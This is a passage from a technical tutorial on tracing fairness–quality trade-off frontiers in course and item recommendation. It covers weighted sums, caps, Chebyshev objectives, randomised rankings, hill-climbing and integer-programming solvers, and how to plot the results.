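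Some problems have no unsupported points. Tanji and colleagues cite a standard result for the losses of several groups. If every loss is a convex function of the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex, varying the weights traces the whole frontier, up to limiting points. Sharma and colleagues prove that every frontier classifier in their setting can be found with some weight, assuming that people's probabilities are spread continuously, so that a small shift in a group's cut-off changes the decision for few people. Course lists, however, change one student at a time. In a large university, each change has a tiny effect on either measure, so the gaps should usually be small, but in a group of 11 transfer students, one list has a large effect.

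### Why even steps in the weight give uneven steps along the frontier

The weight sets the slope of the line, and the solution is the point where a line of that slope touches the frontier. A sharp corner is the solution for a wide range of weights, while a tiny change in weight can move the solution across a nearly straight stretch. Suppose a smooth frontier follows O = 20 × (1 − Q/10)², where O is unfairness and Q is quality loss, both in percent. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 both return the top-scored lists, with no quality loss and 20% unfairness. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 increases quality loss to 4.2% and reduces unfairness to 6.8%. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.35 points of quality loss, and unfairness is already below 0.1% at 0.8.

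The scales of the two measures make this worse. In FaiREO, unfairness often starts in the tens of percent, while the quality loss needed to remove it may be only a few percent. In one family of synthetic datasets with two groups, Polyzou and colleagues removed an average of 22% unfairness for a quality loss of 2%. That is 11 points of unfairness for each point of quality, and the lowest weight in their sweep requires only nine. The fully fair lists therefore have a lower V than the top-scored ones at every weight they used. Polyzou and colleagues also report that small weights were enough to bring unfairness to zero with two groups.

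Sharma and colleagues minimize the error rate plus λ times the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. They show that λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population, so the largest useful weight is known in advance. For a population split 60 to 40, that limit is λ = 0.6, or α = 0.375. Of the nine α values from 0.1 to 0.9, the six from 0.4 upward would exceed the limit and could only repeat the perfectly fair solution.

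#### Rescaling and choosing weights adaptively

One response is to put both measures on the same scale before adding them. Wei and Niethammer train a model on each objective alone, record the objective's lowest and highest values during training, and use these to rescale it to a range from 0 to 1. In the four-student example, one could divide Q by 8.3%, its highest value on the frontier. The switch from T to F would then come at a weight of 0.5 instead of 1/13, and the nine weights would divide evenly around it. However, dividing by 36.1%, the highest quality loss of any assignment, would put the switch at 0.19, and only one of the nine weights would return T. Rescaling only relabels the weights, so it can spread them more usefully but cannot reveal M.

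Even after rescaling, Wei and Niethammer advise against evenly spaced weights, because the solutions tend to form clumps. They space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. With two objectives and an exact solver, one can do better by letting the solutions determine the next weight. Given two known points, with quality losses Q₁ < Q₂ and unfairness O₁ > O₂, the weight at which they tie is:

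```
α = (Q₂ − Q₁) / ((Q₂ − Q₁) + (O₁ − O₂))
```

Solving at this weight either finds a point on the origin's side of the line joining the two, or proves that there is none. If it finds one, the procedure is repeated on each side of the new point. For T and F, the formula gives 1/13, and one run at that weight shows that there are no other corners, which is more informative than nine runs that all return F. In the five-assignment example, starting from A and D gives a weight of 9/29, about 0.31, and solving at that weight finds B. Two more runs, at 1/7 and 7/15, show that there are no other corners.

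de Weck and Willcox cover two more elaborate remedies in an MIT lecture. Normal boundary intersection draws a line between the frontier's end points, marks off equal intervals on it, and searches outwards from each mark at a right angle to the line. The lecture describes the resulting points as remarkably even, but warns that some may not be on the frontier if it is strongly dented, so one has to filter them afterwards. The adaptive weighted sum begins with a coarse sweep, then searches the large gaps again with extra constraints that exclude the points already found. Because of those constraints, it can also reach unsupported points.

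### Capping one measure and minimizing the other

A department that has promised to keep every group's quality loss within 6% can put the promise directly into the problem:

```
minimize O    subject to Q ≤ 6%
```

In the four-student example, only T and M meet the cap. M has less unfairness, so it is the solution. Optimization textbooks call this the ε-constraint method, where ε is the cap.

Every frontier point, supported or not, can be found by setting the cap to that point's quality loss. No assignment within the cap can have less unfairness, because such an assignment would dominate the point. As with α = 1, there may be ties. For example, with a cap of 25%, both F and an assignment with a 22.2% quality loss have zero unfairness. Ceyhan describes the usual fix, adding a very small multiple of the capped measure to the objective.

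This method can also list the whole frontier. The first run has no cap and breaks ties by quality, which gives F in the example. Setting the cap just below F's quality loss then gives M, and setting it just below M's gives T. T has no quality loss, so the list is complete. This takes one run per frontier point, however the points are arranged, but a real department may have far too many points to list.

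Biega and colleagues took this approach in 2018, minimizing unfairness while requiring the NDCG of each reordered ranking to stay above a threshold. They could instead have capped unfairness and maximized quality, but they considered measures of ranking quality easier to interpret. For FaiREO, another reason to constrain quality is that a cap on Q can always be met, since the top-scored lists have no quality loss, while a cap on O may be impossible to meet. For example, with the even split between 60 men and 40 women, no cap below 25% can be met.

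The result also depends on whose loss the cap limits. Biega and colleagues cap the loss in each ranking separately, though they mention capping the average instead. In FaiREO, a cap on Q limits a group's loss. Under a 6% cap on Q, A1 still loses 0.1 of 0.9, or 11%, which the cap allows only because A2 loses nothing. Capping each student's loss at 10% would rule out M and leave T as the only option.

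Caps are easier to discuss than weights. A department can debate a rule that no group loses more than 6%, but the consequences of α = 0.3 become clear only after solving the problem. *Querywise Fair Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong and Momma, 2023) criticizes weighted sums in fair search ranking because a designer who wants to limit unfairness has to choose a weight and then find out which limit it implies. However, a cap can make the problem harder to solve, particularly for methods that improve a model in small steps.

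### Minimizing the larger of the two terms

The Chebyshev objective, or weighted maximum, keeps the weights but replaces the sum with a maximum:

```
minimize  max{ w × O, (1 − w) × Q }
```

The weight is called w here because it differs in meaning from α. The points where this maximum is at most a given value fill a rectangle with one corner at the origin. Minimizing the maximum shrinks the rectangle, keeping its proportions, until only its edge touches the feasible set. The rectangle's outer corner can reach into a dent in the set's boundary that a straight line would pass over.

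This objective selects a frontier point with positive values on both axes when w makes that point's two terms equal. Any assignment with an equal or lower maximum must then be at least as good on both measures, and a different point that met this condition would dominate the frontier point, which is impossible. In the four-student example, the objective selects M for every w between 1/19 and 1/7. A sweep from 0.1 to 0.9 would return M once and F eight times, so the results still cluster even though the sweep now finds M.

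The formula assumes that zero is attainable on each axis. If it isn't, one first subtracts the lowest attainable value, as Wei and Niethammer do.

Because the maximum ignores the smaller term, minimizing it can select dominated solutions. In the example, M and F tie at w = 1/7 with the assignment that moves only B1, at (8.3%, 50%), even though F has the same quality loss as that assignment and no unfairness. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with a second step that takes the solution with the lowest sum among those with the lowest maximum. In the example, this selects F. They balance unfairness in the decisions people receive against unfairness in the outcomes that follow, and they rely on a result that repeating the two steps over all weights recovers the entire frontier. Since they have to estimate both kinds of unfairness from data, they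 accept any solution within a small tolerance of the minimum at each step. They also show that the number of weights need only grow roughly in line with √(n/log n), where n is the number of people in the data.

Mahapatra and colleagues use the same objective to limit unfairness. They give relevance loss, which is at most 1, a weight of 1 and unfairness a weight of λ. If some ranking system has unfairness of at most 1/λ, the larger of its two weighted terms is at most 1. The minimum of the objective is then also at most 1, so the solution's unfairness cannot exceed 1/λ. For example, a weight of 20 guarantees unfairness of at most 0.05 if some system can achieve this and the solver finds the minimum.

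The Chebyshev objective can in principle reach every trade-off, but it may still be a poor way to train a particular model. Mahapatra and colleagues got mixed results when they trained ranking models on data about loan applicants, web pages and products. With strict limits on unfairness, the Chebyshev objective gave clearly more relevant rankings than the weighted sum on the loan and product data, but with looser limits the weighted sum did better. On the web pages, the basic Chebyshev method did no better than a model trained only for relevance. The researchers attribute this to the method working on whichever term is larger at the time, which on that dataset was always relevance.

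### How randomised ranking fills in the gaps

The gap around M exists because each student either sees a course or doesn't. A randomised ranking draws each student's list from a probability distribution, so a student can have a two-thirds chance of seeing a given course. One can then judge unfairness and quality loss using the expected number of students who see each course instead of the actual number.

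Suppose the recommender follows plan s with probability t and plan r otherwise. Each expected count is the weighted average of the counts under the two plans, and so is each group's expected total score. Unfairness adds up absolute gaps between actual and fair counts, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Taking the maximum over groups preserves the inequality, so:

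```
O(mixture) ≤ t × O(s) + (1 − t) × O(r)
Q(mixture) ≤ t × Q(s) + (1 − t) × Q(r)
```

The mixture's point is at least as good on both measures as some point on the line joining s and r. No frontier point can lie on the worse side of such a line, because some mixture would dominate it. The frontier is therefore convex and has no unsupported points.

In the four-student example, the new frontier consists of two straight edges joining three corners:

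| Expected Q | Expected O | Chance that A1 sees Y | Chance that A2 sees Y | Chance that B1 sees X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.6% | 16.7% | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7.6% | 0 | 1 | 1/11 | 10/11 |

B2 always sees Y. At the middle corner, moving A1 lowers group A's score by 5.6%. Group B can lose the same amount without raising Q, which is enough to move B1 two times out of three. This puts the point far below the dotted line between T and F, where unfairness is 33% at the same quality loss. With a 6% cap on Q, the lowest unfairness is now 13%, compared with 50% for M.

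The middle corner is the solution for weights between 0.063 and 0.108. A sweep from 0.1 to 0.9 returns it once and the perfectly fair corner eight times, so many weights still give the same solution even with randomising. Randomising also does not let a weight select a single point in the middle of an edge, because at the weight where two corners tie, every point on the edge between them ties too. A cap is the simplest way to choose one of these points.

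The argument works for exposure too. With the weights 1/log₂(1 + position) from earlier, a single ranking of two equally relevant items gives one an exposure of 1 and the other 0.63, but choosing between the two orders at random with equal probability gives each an expected exposure of 0.82. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022), in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, study the set of all expected exposures that such mixing can achieve. This set contains the exposures from single rankings, which are its corners, and every point between them. They show that a mixture of at most n rankings of n items can produce any point in the set, and they compute the whole frontier between relevance and fairness to items.

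Singh and Joachims also randomise because it makes the computation easier. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but expected relevance and exposure depend only on the probability of each item appearing in each position. These probabilities form a table of 100 numbers. Finding the best table is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

Convexity requires the freedom to mix any rankings in any proportions. Mahapatra and colleagues also use randomised rankings, but restrict them to Plackett–Luce distributions. Such a distribution gives each item a score and fills the list from the top, drawing from the remaining items with probabilities that increase with their scores. A mixture of two Plackett–Luce distributions is usually not another one. For three items, a general distribution over the six possible rankings has five free parameters, while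 a Plackett–Luce distribution has only two. None of the frontiers in Mahapatra and colleagues' experiments were convex, so the choice between a weighted sum and the Chebyshev objective still mattered.

With randomisation, a single draw may still be unfair. At the middle corner, one draw in three leaves B1 with Y and has an unfairness of 50%. The other two have no unfairness but a quality loss of 8.3%. The corner's quality loss of 5.6% and unfairness of 16.7% are averages that no single draw matches.

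The result of a single draw also depends on whether the recommender draws each student's course independently. If it does so at the perfectly fair corner, unfairness is 50% in about one draw in six. If it instead uses F ten times out of 11 and shows everyone Y the remaining time, the probabilities in the table stay the same and every draw is perfectly fair. However, group A loses 27.8% of its score when everyone is shown Y.

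Repetition brings the averages closer to their expected values, but random draws can stray from the intended proportions for some time. Kletti and colleagues therefore replace the random draws with a fixed schedule that spaces the rankings out in nearly the right proportions. They assume that users repeat the same query many times. This assumption suits a search engine or a music service better than a department whose students may look at only one list of courses before they register.

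## Algorithms that compute a recommendation for each weight

The guarantees for the fairness weight hold only if each run minimizes V, and nobody can find the minimum by checking every assignment. Some algorithms improve a single assignment in small steps. Others rewrite the problem in a form a standard solver can handle, or change the recommender's training so that its scores lead to fairer lists.

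### Hill climbing on fixed scores

Polyzou and colleagues use greedy hill climbing. The algorithm starts from the top-scored lists, a natural choice because they have no quality loss. Each move replaces one course in one student's list with a course the student isn't currently shown. The algorithm calculates V for every candidate move, makes the move that gives the lowest V, and repeats this until no move lowers V.

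In the four-student example at α = 0.5, the top-scored lists have a V of 50. Moving A1 to Y lowers V to 27.8, more than any other single move does. Moving B1 to X then lowers it to 4.2, and the search stops at F, the true minimum. At α = 0.09, the same procedure fails. The top-scored lists have a V of 9.0, and the best single move raises it to 9.6, so the search stops immediately, even though making both moves would lower V to 7.6. These lists are a local minimum, meaning that no single move lowers V but a combination of moves does.

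Polyzou and colleagues' simplest variant, GHC(NoNe), evaluates every possible swap in a student's recommendations. Each of the n students has k courses to remove and m − k to add, where m is the number of courses, so there are nk(m − k) candidate swaps. With 188 students and 59 courses, that is 50,760 candidates, and the algorithm evaluates them again after every swap it makes. Each evaluation takes little computation because a swap changes only two courses' contributions to unfairness and one student's contribution to quality.

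GHC(Gc) searches a much smaller set of moves. It picks the group with the highest unfairness, and then the course that this group sees most in excess of its fair share:

```
excess of course j in group p  =  n_p(j) − x(j,p) × n(j)
```

The algorithm considers only moves that take this course away from a student in this group. If none of them lowers V, it tries the group's next course and eventually the next group, and it stops once it has tried them all. For the transfer students, a group of about 11, it considers at most 594 moves at a time.

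This restriction can lead the search to a worse solution. In the four-student example at α = 0.5, both groups start with 100% unfairness. If ties go to group A, the algorithm moves A1 to Y, as before. The groups are still tied, so it selects group A again, where X is still in excess. The only candidate is moving A2 to Y, which lowers V from 27.8 to 13.9, so the algorithm makes this move without comparing it with moving B1. Everyone now sees Y, and no single move lowers V further. Unfairness is zero but quality loss is 27.8%, so F, with a loss of 8.3%, dominates this solution. In Polyzou and colleagues' tests, however, the restricted search, GHC(Gc), generally reached lower unfairness than the full search.

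GHC-Inc raises the weight gradually. It runs GHC(Gc) at α = 0.1 until it reaches a local minimum, then uses those lists as the starting point for α = 0.2, and so on up to the weight requested. The early steps put most of the weight on quality, so the algorithm is less likely to make swaps that lose a lot of quality before it has tried swaps that lose little. A sweep also takes less computation, since a run up to 0.9 passes through the solutions for the eight lower weights. Once GHC-Inc reaches a local minimum with zero unfairness, it stays there, because any swap that improves quality would have to add unfairness, which a higher weight penalizes more.

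GHC-Tabu is designed to escape local minima. When GHC(Gc) would stop, GHC-Tabu makes the move that raises V the least and continues. To avoid immediately undoing its moves, it keeps a "tabu list" of recent additions to students' lists, which it normally cannot remove. Polyzou and colleagues keep the last 50 additions on this list and allow 150 worsening moves before the search ends. The algorithm can remove an addition on the tabu list if doing so gives a lower V than any found so far.

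These rules all matter when everyone in the four-student example sees Y. The tabu list forbids moving A1 or A2 back to X, so the least harmful moves available are giving X to B1 or B2. Either one raises V from 13.9 to 38.9. Suppose the algorithm chooses B1. Moving A2 back to X would now give F, with a V of 4.2. That move is on the tabu list, but the algorithm can make it because 4.2 is lower than any V found so far.

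None of the four variants can tell whether it has found the minimum, so their trade-off curves may include dominated points.

### Integer programmes and their relaxations

An integer programme finds the best set of whole-number decisions under linear constraints. FaiREO's problem fits this form, although Polyzou and colleagues did not solve it that way. Let w(i,j) be 1 if student i sees course j and 0 otherwise. The counts n(j) and n_p(j) are then sums of these variables, as is each group's total score. Only the absolute values and the maxima are not linear, and extra variables can replace them:

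```
minimize    α × O + (1 − α) × Q

subject to  Σ_j w(i,j) = k                              for each student i
            d(j,p) ≥  n_p(j) − x(j,p) × n(j)            for each course j and group p
            d(j,p) ≥  x(j,p) × n(j) − n_p(j)            for each course j and group p
            O ≥ Σ_j d(j,p) / (n_p × k)                  for each group p
            Q ≥ q_p                                     for each group p
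            w(i,j) is 0 or 1
```

Because the objective pushes O and Q down, each ends up equal to the largest group value. If a solver finishes and α is strictly between 0 and 1, its solution is on the Pareto frontier. However, integer programming is NP-hard in general, so solving times can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. With 188 students and 59 courses, there are 11,092 yes-or-no decisions.

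A linear relaxation allows each w(i,j) to be any number from 0 to 1, which makes the problem a linear programme and much easier to solve. The solution may assign a value such as 2/3 to a student and a course. This can be read as the probability that the student is shown the course, in which case the relaxation solves the randomised version of the problem exactly. To get ordinary lists, the fractional values must be rounded.

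The relaxation also gives a lower bound on the minimum V, because its options include every ordinary assignment. In the four-student example at α = 0.09, where hill climbing stopped at a V of 9.0, the lowest V in the relaxation is 6.6. The relaxed solution with that V moves A1 to Y and gives B1 a two-thirds share of X. Rounding that share up to 1 gives F, with a V of 7.6. F is therefore within about one point of the minimum, which we can tell without checking the other assignments.

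Rounding matters less when there are many students. If the solver returns a corner of the feasible region, as the standard simplex method does, the number of students with fractional entries cannot exceed the number of constraints that link different students' lists. With 59 courses and three groups, there are roughly 180 such constraints. Nearly all the students in a department of 188 could therefore need rounding, but in a university with 20,000 students and the same courses, fewer than 1% would.

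### How the solvers compare

Seputis and colleagues compared several solvers on a related problem for online marketplaces. Their programme chooses k items for each customer to minimize the losses of the worst-off customer groups, while guaranteeing each producer a minimum number of recommendations. They set this guarantee at half the highest minimum that all producers could receive at once.

The relaxed solution was rounded in three ways. Threshold rounding sets every value of at least 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. Top-k rounding sets each customer's k largest values to 1 and the rest to 0. Random rounding sets each entry to 1 independently, with probability equal to its fractional value, so a list meant to contain ten items can end up with nine or eleven.

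They also tested two gradient methods, which start from a trial solution and repeatedly adjust all the entries in the direction that most reduces a loss. These methods run well on graphics processors. A smooth function keeps each entry between 0 and 1 and becomes steeper during the run, which pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. The soft-penalty method adds the squared violations of the constraints to the loss. The augmented Lagrangian method also gives each constraint its own multiplier, which sets how heavily the loss weights violations of that constraint.

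On Amazon data with 500 customers, 500 producers and ten items per customer, the results were:

| Solver | Rounding | Customer utility | Lists too short | Lists too long | Producers below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programme | none | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear relaxation | threshold or top-k | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear relaxation | random | 0.95 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | threshold | 0.95 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
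| Augmented Lagrangian | top-k | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | random | 0.95 | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Soft penalties | top-k | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft penalties | threshold or random | 0.92 | 0 | 1% | 0 |

The linear relaxation with threshold or top-k rounding matched the exact solver and broke no constraints. The soft-penalty method mostly respected the constraints but lost some utility, and the gap was slightly larger with 25 items per customer (0.90 against 0.94). The augmented Lagrangian's utility should be judged alongside its violations, because breaking constraints makes the problem easier and can even produce points that appear to lie beyond the frontier.

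The gradient methods were worth considering only on larger problems, where they ran about 1.5 times as fast as the commercial solver Gurobi but occasionally broke constraints. For a department with a few hundred students, a linear relaxation seems the better first choice, particularly because it also gives a bound on the optimal value.

### Matrices of rank probabilities

When rank matters, one can optimize the table of rank probabilities that Singh and Joachims use, whose rows and columns each sum to 1. If fairness is a linear constraint, each solution has the highest relevance possible at that level of fairness. Kletti and colleagues point out that requiring perfect fairness gives only one end of the frontier. One can trace the rest by subtracting a multiple of unfairness from relevance, maximizing the result, and varying the multiple. If unfairness is a squared distance from target exposures,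 this is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers can handle.

The Birkhoff–von Neumann method then turns the table into rankings. It finds a ranking that uses only cells with positive probability, gives it as much probability as those cells allow, subtracts that probability from those cells and repeats. It can need up to (n − 1)² + 1 rankings for n items, or 9,802 for 100 items. Kletti and colleagues estimate that the computation required by the linear programming approach grows with the fifth power of n, so doubling the number of items would multiply it by 32.

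### Reading the frontier from the expohedron

Relevance and fairness depend only on how much exposure each item receives, so Kletti and colleagues avoid most of this work by replacing the probabilities with n numbers, one exposure per item. They call the set of achievable exposures the expohedron. Each of its corners corresponds to a single ranking, so with three items it is a hexagon.

Checking whether a point belongs to this set is easy. With three items and weights of 1/log₂(1 + position), the positions provide exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. No item can average more than 1, no two items can total more than 1.63, and all three must total 2.13. The same kind of test works for any number of items.

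To find the frontier, the algorithm starts at the target exposures, where unfairness is zero. It then shifts exposure towards more relevant items, in the direction that gains the most relevance per unit of distance from the target. When it hits the boundary, it continues along the boundary in the best direction still available until it reaches the ranking sorted by relevance.

Kletti and colleagues draw this path for three items with relevance 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, with targets proportional to relevance. The path has two straight pieces:

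| Point | Exposure of the three items | Relevance lost | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.77, 0.71, 0.65 | 1.5% | 0 |
| Bend | 0.92, 0.71, 0.50 | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Sorted by relevance | 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |

On the first piece, the least relevant item loses exposure to the most relevant one. At the bend, that item is always in last place, so it can't lose any more exposure. After that, the only change is how often the other two items swap places. These three points and the lines between them form the whole frontier in terms of exposure, and finding them didn't require choosing a weight.

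A similar geometric procedure turns a point into rankings. The algorithm picks a corner, draws a line from it through the point to the far boundary, and repeats the step on the face where the line ends. This gives at most n rankings. At the bend above, two rankings are enough. One lists the items in order of relevance and is used 78% of the time, and the other reverses the top two and is used 22% of the time.

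Finding the frontier and decomposing a point each take time proportional to n² log n. On web-search data with fewer than 100 items per query, Kletti and colleagues computed a whole frontier in an average of 0.02 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the quadratic programme. Decomposing a solution took 0.5 seconds, compared with 29. They also tested a controller, a heuristic that adds a bonus to the scores of items that have fallen behind their target. Its points were almost indistinguishable from the frontier, and it was faster for runs of up to several thousand rankings, but it has no guarantee.

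The method works only if unfairness is the straight-line distance from the target exposures, attention depends only on position, and more relevant items have targets at least as high as those of less relevant ones. It handles one query at a time and measures fairness to individual items.

*Towards Efficient Pareto-Optimal Utility-Fairness Between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Dinh, Le and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to groups of items. The path is harder to follow for groups because many different exposures can give a group the same total. The preprint of the same title (Mai and Hoang, 2024) describes an exact algorithm that compares the neighbouring faces at every bend and takes the one with the best trade-off. Nobody can predict how many faces the path will cross, and the running time grew so quickly that the researchers used the algorithm only to check their theory.

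All the corners of an expohedron lie on a sphere, so their practical version replaces the chain of straight pieces with smooth arcs on the sphere and projects them back. A quadratic programme supplies a few exact points to anchor the arcs, and the curve approaches the true frontier as the number of anchors grows. On web-search data, the finer of two settings took about 1 second to produce a frontier, while a 20-point sweep of the quadratic programme took 4.5 seconds. The points between anchors are approximate, so some may be slightly dominated.

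### Frank–Wolfe methods for many users

An item's total exposure depends on every user's list, so fairness across users makes each ranking depend on the others. A full table of rank probabilities for 15,000 listeners, 15,000 artists and 40 positions would have nine billion entries.

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm avoids working with the whole table. At each step, it gives each item an adjusted score for each user, equal to how much the objective would improve if the item had slightly more exposure to that user. It then sorts each user's items by adjusted score, which gives one ordinary ranking per user, and mixes these rankings into a running average of the previous ones. Sorting is enough because, when the scores are fixed, putting the highest first is always best.

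Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, use this method to balance users' benefits against items' exposure. They maximize a welfare function:

```
W = (1 − λ) × Σ over users of f(benefit)  +  λ × Σ over items of g(exposure)
```

The functions f and g, such as the logarithm, rise more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The weight λ shifts the emphasis between users and items. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, the best rankings are Pareto-efficient for the individual users and items. They are also Lorenz-efficient, which is a stronger property. It means that when users and items are each ordered from worst-off to best-off, no other ranking can raise the total benefit of a worst-off portion of either group without lowering the total for another such portion. As f and g curve more sharply,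 the best rankings come closer to helping the worst-off first.

Subtracting a measure of inequality from total benefit does not provide this protection. Do and colleagues show that making exposure proportional to an item's quality, a popular target, can sometimes reduce users' benefits while making exposure more unequal. Their welfare functions avoid this, but varying λ and the curvature may not produce every Lorenz-efficient ranking. The rank-weighted sums of Do and Usunier can generate all of them, because they treat each point on the Lorenz curve as an objective with its own weight.

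A deployed recommender usually has to respond to users one at a time. Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*, adapt Frank–Wolfe to this setting. When a user arrives, their algorithm adjusts that user's scores, sorts the items, shows the result and updates its running totals. One of their objectives is very close to FaiREO's idea of fairness, since it aims to expose each item equally to different groups of users. The adjustment has roughly this form:

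```
adjusted score = score − c × (exposure in the user's group − average over groups)
```

Here c is larger when fairness has more weight or when the group is small. The programming course scores 0.77 for men and 0.74 for women, and the cut-off is 0.75. If every man and no woman has seen it so far, the average exposure is 0.5. With c = 0.03 for both groups, the adjusted score is 0.755 for both, so women start to see the course and men continue to see it. The women's bonus shrinks as their exposure rises.

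The online algorithm's average distance from the best objective value shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t users. The batch version, which handles all users at each step, has a better rate of 1/t. But in tests on music data, the online version was ahead for the first thousand passes through the users, and the batch version caught up later. With a heavy fairness weight, the online algorithm's early rankings were fair but poor for users. Usunier and colleagues fixed this by raising the weight gradually, much as GHC-Inc does.

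Frank–Wolfe requires an objective without sharp corners. FaiREO's absolute values and maxima have such corners, so using Frank–Wolfe would require replacing these functions with smooth approximations. The resulting solutions would be close to the frontier only if the approximations were close to the original functions.

### Changing the scores during training

A recommender can also be trained to be fairer, usually with a fairness penalty in the training loss. Each penalty weight requires training a new model, which can take far more computation than reranking existing lists. If the model is a neural network, training may also stop at a local minimum, so the result may not be on the frontier. FaiREO's quality loss depends on one recommender's scores, so comparing these models requires another measure, usually accuracy on held-out data.

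Training on small batches of examples causes another problem. Ordinary prediction error is a sum over all the examples, so the noise in the batch estimates cancels on average. The loss of the worst-off group doesn't add up in this way. Suppose groups A and B have losses of 1 and 3 in one batch, and 3 and 1 in the next. Each group's total loss is 4, but the worst-off group's losses in the two batches add up to 6. Because each batch has a large gap, training on one batch at a time adjusts the model to help B and then A, even though the groups are equal over both batches.

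Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, call this error the Jensen gap, after a mathematical inequality about averages of curved functions. They express the fairness goal by raising each group's total loss to a power greater than 1, so that large losses count for more. With a power of 2, the full data in the example give 4² + 4² = 32, but the batches give only 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the gap grew with smaller batches or more groups. A batch of 32 examples can contain only a few from some groups and none from others.

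Their method, FairDual, aims to protect the worst-off group of items, such as a news category that rarely gets recommended. It gives each group a weight and minimizes the weighted sum of the groups' prediction errors. As long as the weights are fixed, this sum adds up correctly across batches. The fairness problem then becomes one of finding the right weights, which FairDual updates after every batch:

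1. Multiply each example's prediction error by its group's current weight, and adjust the model to reduce the total.
2. Estimate how highly the model would now rank each group's items. To save time, FairDual uses a random sample of items and a frozen copy of the part of the model that represents them.
3. Raise the weights of groups that are falling short, using a running average of recent batches so that one unusual batch has little effect.

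The weights come from the dual of the original problem, a standard reformulation that assigns each constraint a penalty for violating it. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Jensen gap. With a suitable step size, the bound varies inversely with the square root of the batch size, so batches four times as large would halve it. The bound also grows with the square of the number of groups. It covers only the error due to batching, so, as usual with neural networks, it remains uncertain whether the network has reached its best solution.

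On a news dataset, Xu and colleagues added FairDual to BigRec, a recommender built on a language model. For lists of five, the score of the worst-off fifth of groups rose from 1.63% to 2.82%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 1.02% to 1.15%. As they increased the emphasis on fairness, accuracy first improved and then fell. They attribute the improvement to reduced popularity bias, the tendency to recommend items that are already popular. FaiREO's plot could not show such an improvement because its quality loss cannot be negative.

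### Guarantees and costs

In the table, "frontier" means the frontier for the objectives that each method uses, which often differ from FaiREO's O and Q.

| Method | Type of fairness | Cost | Are its points on the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHC(NoNe) | Each user group's share of each item | nk(m − k) candidates per move | No guarantee |
| GHC(Gc) | Same | Far fewer candidates per move | No guarantee |
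| GHC-Inc | Same | One run covers a whole sweep | No guarantee |
| GHC-Tabu | Same | GHC(Gc) plus up to 150 worsening moves | No guarantee |
| Integer programme | Any measure that linear constraints can express | Can grow explosively | Yes, if solved fully with positive weights |
| Linear relaxation | Same | Moderate | Yes if randomised; rounding can lose this, but there is a bound |
| Gradient solvers | Same, or smooth measures | Suited to large problems on graphics processors | No guarantee, and may break constraints |
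| Rank-probability programmes | Exposure of items or item groups | Grows as n⁵, for each point | Yes |
| Expohedron, individual items | Distance from target exposures | Grows as n² log n, for the whole frontier | Yes |
| Expohedron, item groups | Distance from group targets | Unpredictable if exact, moderate if approximate | Yes if exact; otherwise close, with enough anchors |
| Frank–Wolfe | Any smooth, concave objective, for users or items | One sort per user per step | Approaches it as the steps continue |
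| Training penalty | Any measure that training can reduce | One trained model per weight | No guarantee, and batches can add bias |
| FairDual | Worst-off item group | One trained model per setting | No guarantee, but the batching error has a limit |

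## How to draw and read the trade-off plot

A sweep produces one solution for each weight, and most of the algorithms above cannot guarantee that any of these solutions is on the Pareto frontier. Plotting the solutions shows how much quality was lost with each reduction in unfairness, and often shows whether the search went wrong.

### Drawing the points

Suppose that two invented methods, A and B, rerank the same top-scored lists for the same students. Each pair gives quality loss and then unfairness, in percent:

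| Fairness weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 32) | (0, 32) |
| 0.1 | (1, 20) | (2, 12) |
| 0.3 | (3, 8) | (4, 9) |
| 0.5 | (6, 2) | (5, 1) |

To plot them:

1. Put the quality loss of the most degraded group on the horizontal axis and the unfairness to the most affected group on the vertical axis. Start both axes at zero, so that the ideal point is visible.
2. Include the top-scored lists, which are the solution at α = 0. Without them, a reader can't tell how unfair the lists were to begin with. Polyzou and colleagues leave this solution out of their scatter plots, although their bar charts include it.
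3. Label each point with its method and weight.
4. Keep the dominated points, but mark them differently. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, illustrate this with blue stars for non-dominated points and grey dots for the rest, while *FAROS* (2025) uses red and blue. Deleting the dominated points would hide how often a method gives up quality for nothing.

In this plot, T marks the top-scored lists, capital letters mark non-dominated points, and lowercase letters mark dominated ones. The vertical axis skips from 20 to 32.

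```
unfairness (%)
32 T(0)----+
 ~ ~       |
20 |       A(0.1)--+
   |               |
18 |               |
   |               |
16 |               |
   |               |
14 |               |
   |               |
12 |               B(0.1)--+
   |                       |
10 |                       |
   |                       |       b(0.3)
 8 |                       A(0.3)----------+
   |                                       |
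 6 |                                       |
   |                                       |
 4 |                                       |
   |                                       |
 2 |                                       |       a(0.5)
   |                                       B(0.5)-----------
 0 *-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+
   0       1       2       3       4       5       6       7   quality loss (%)
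```

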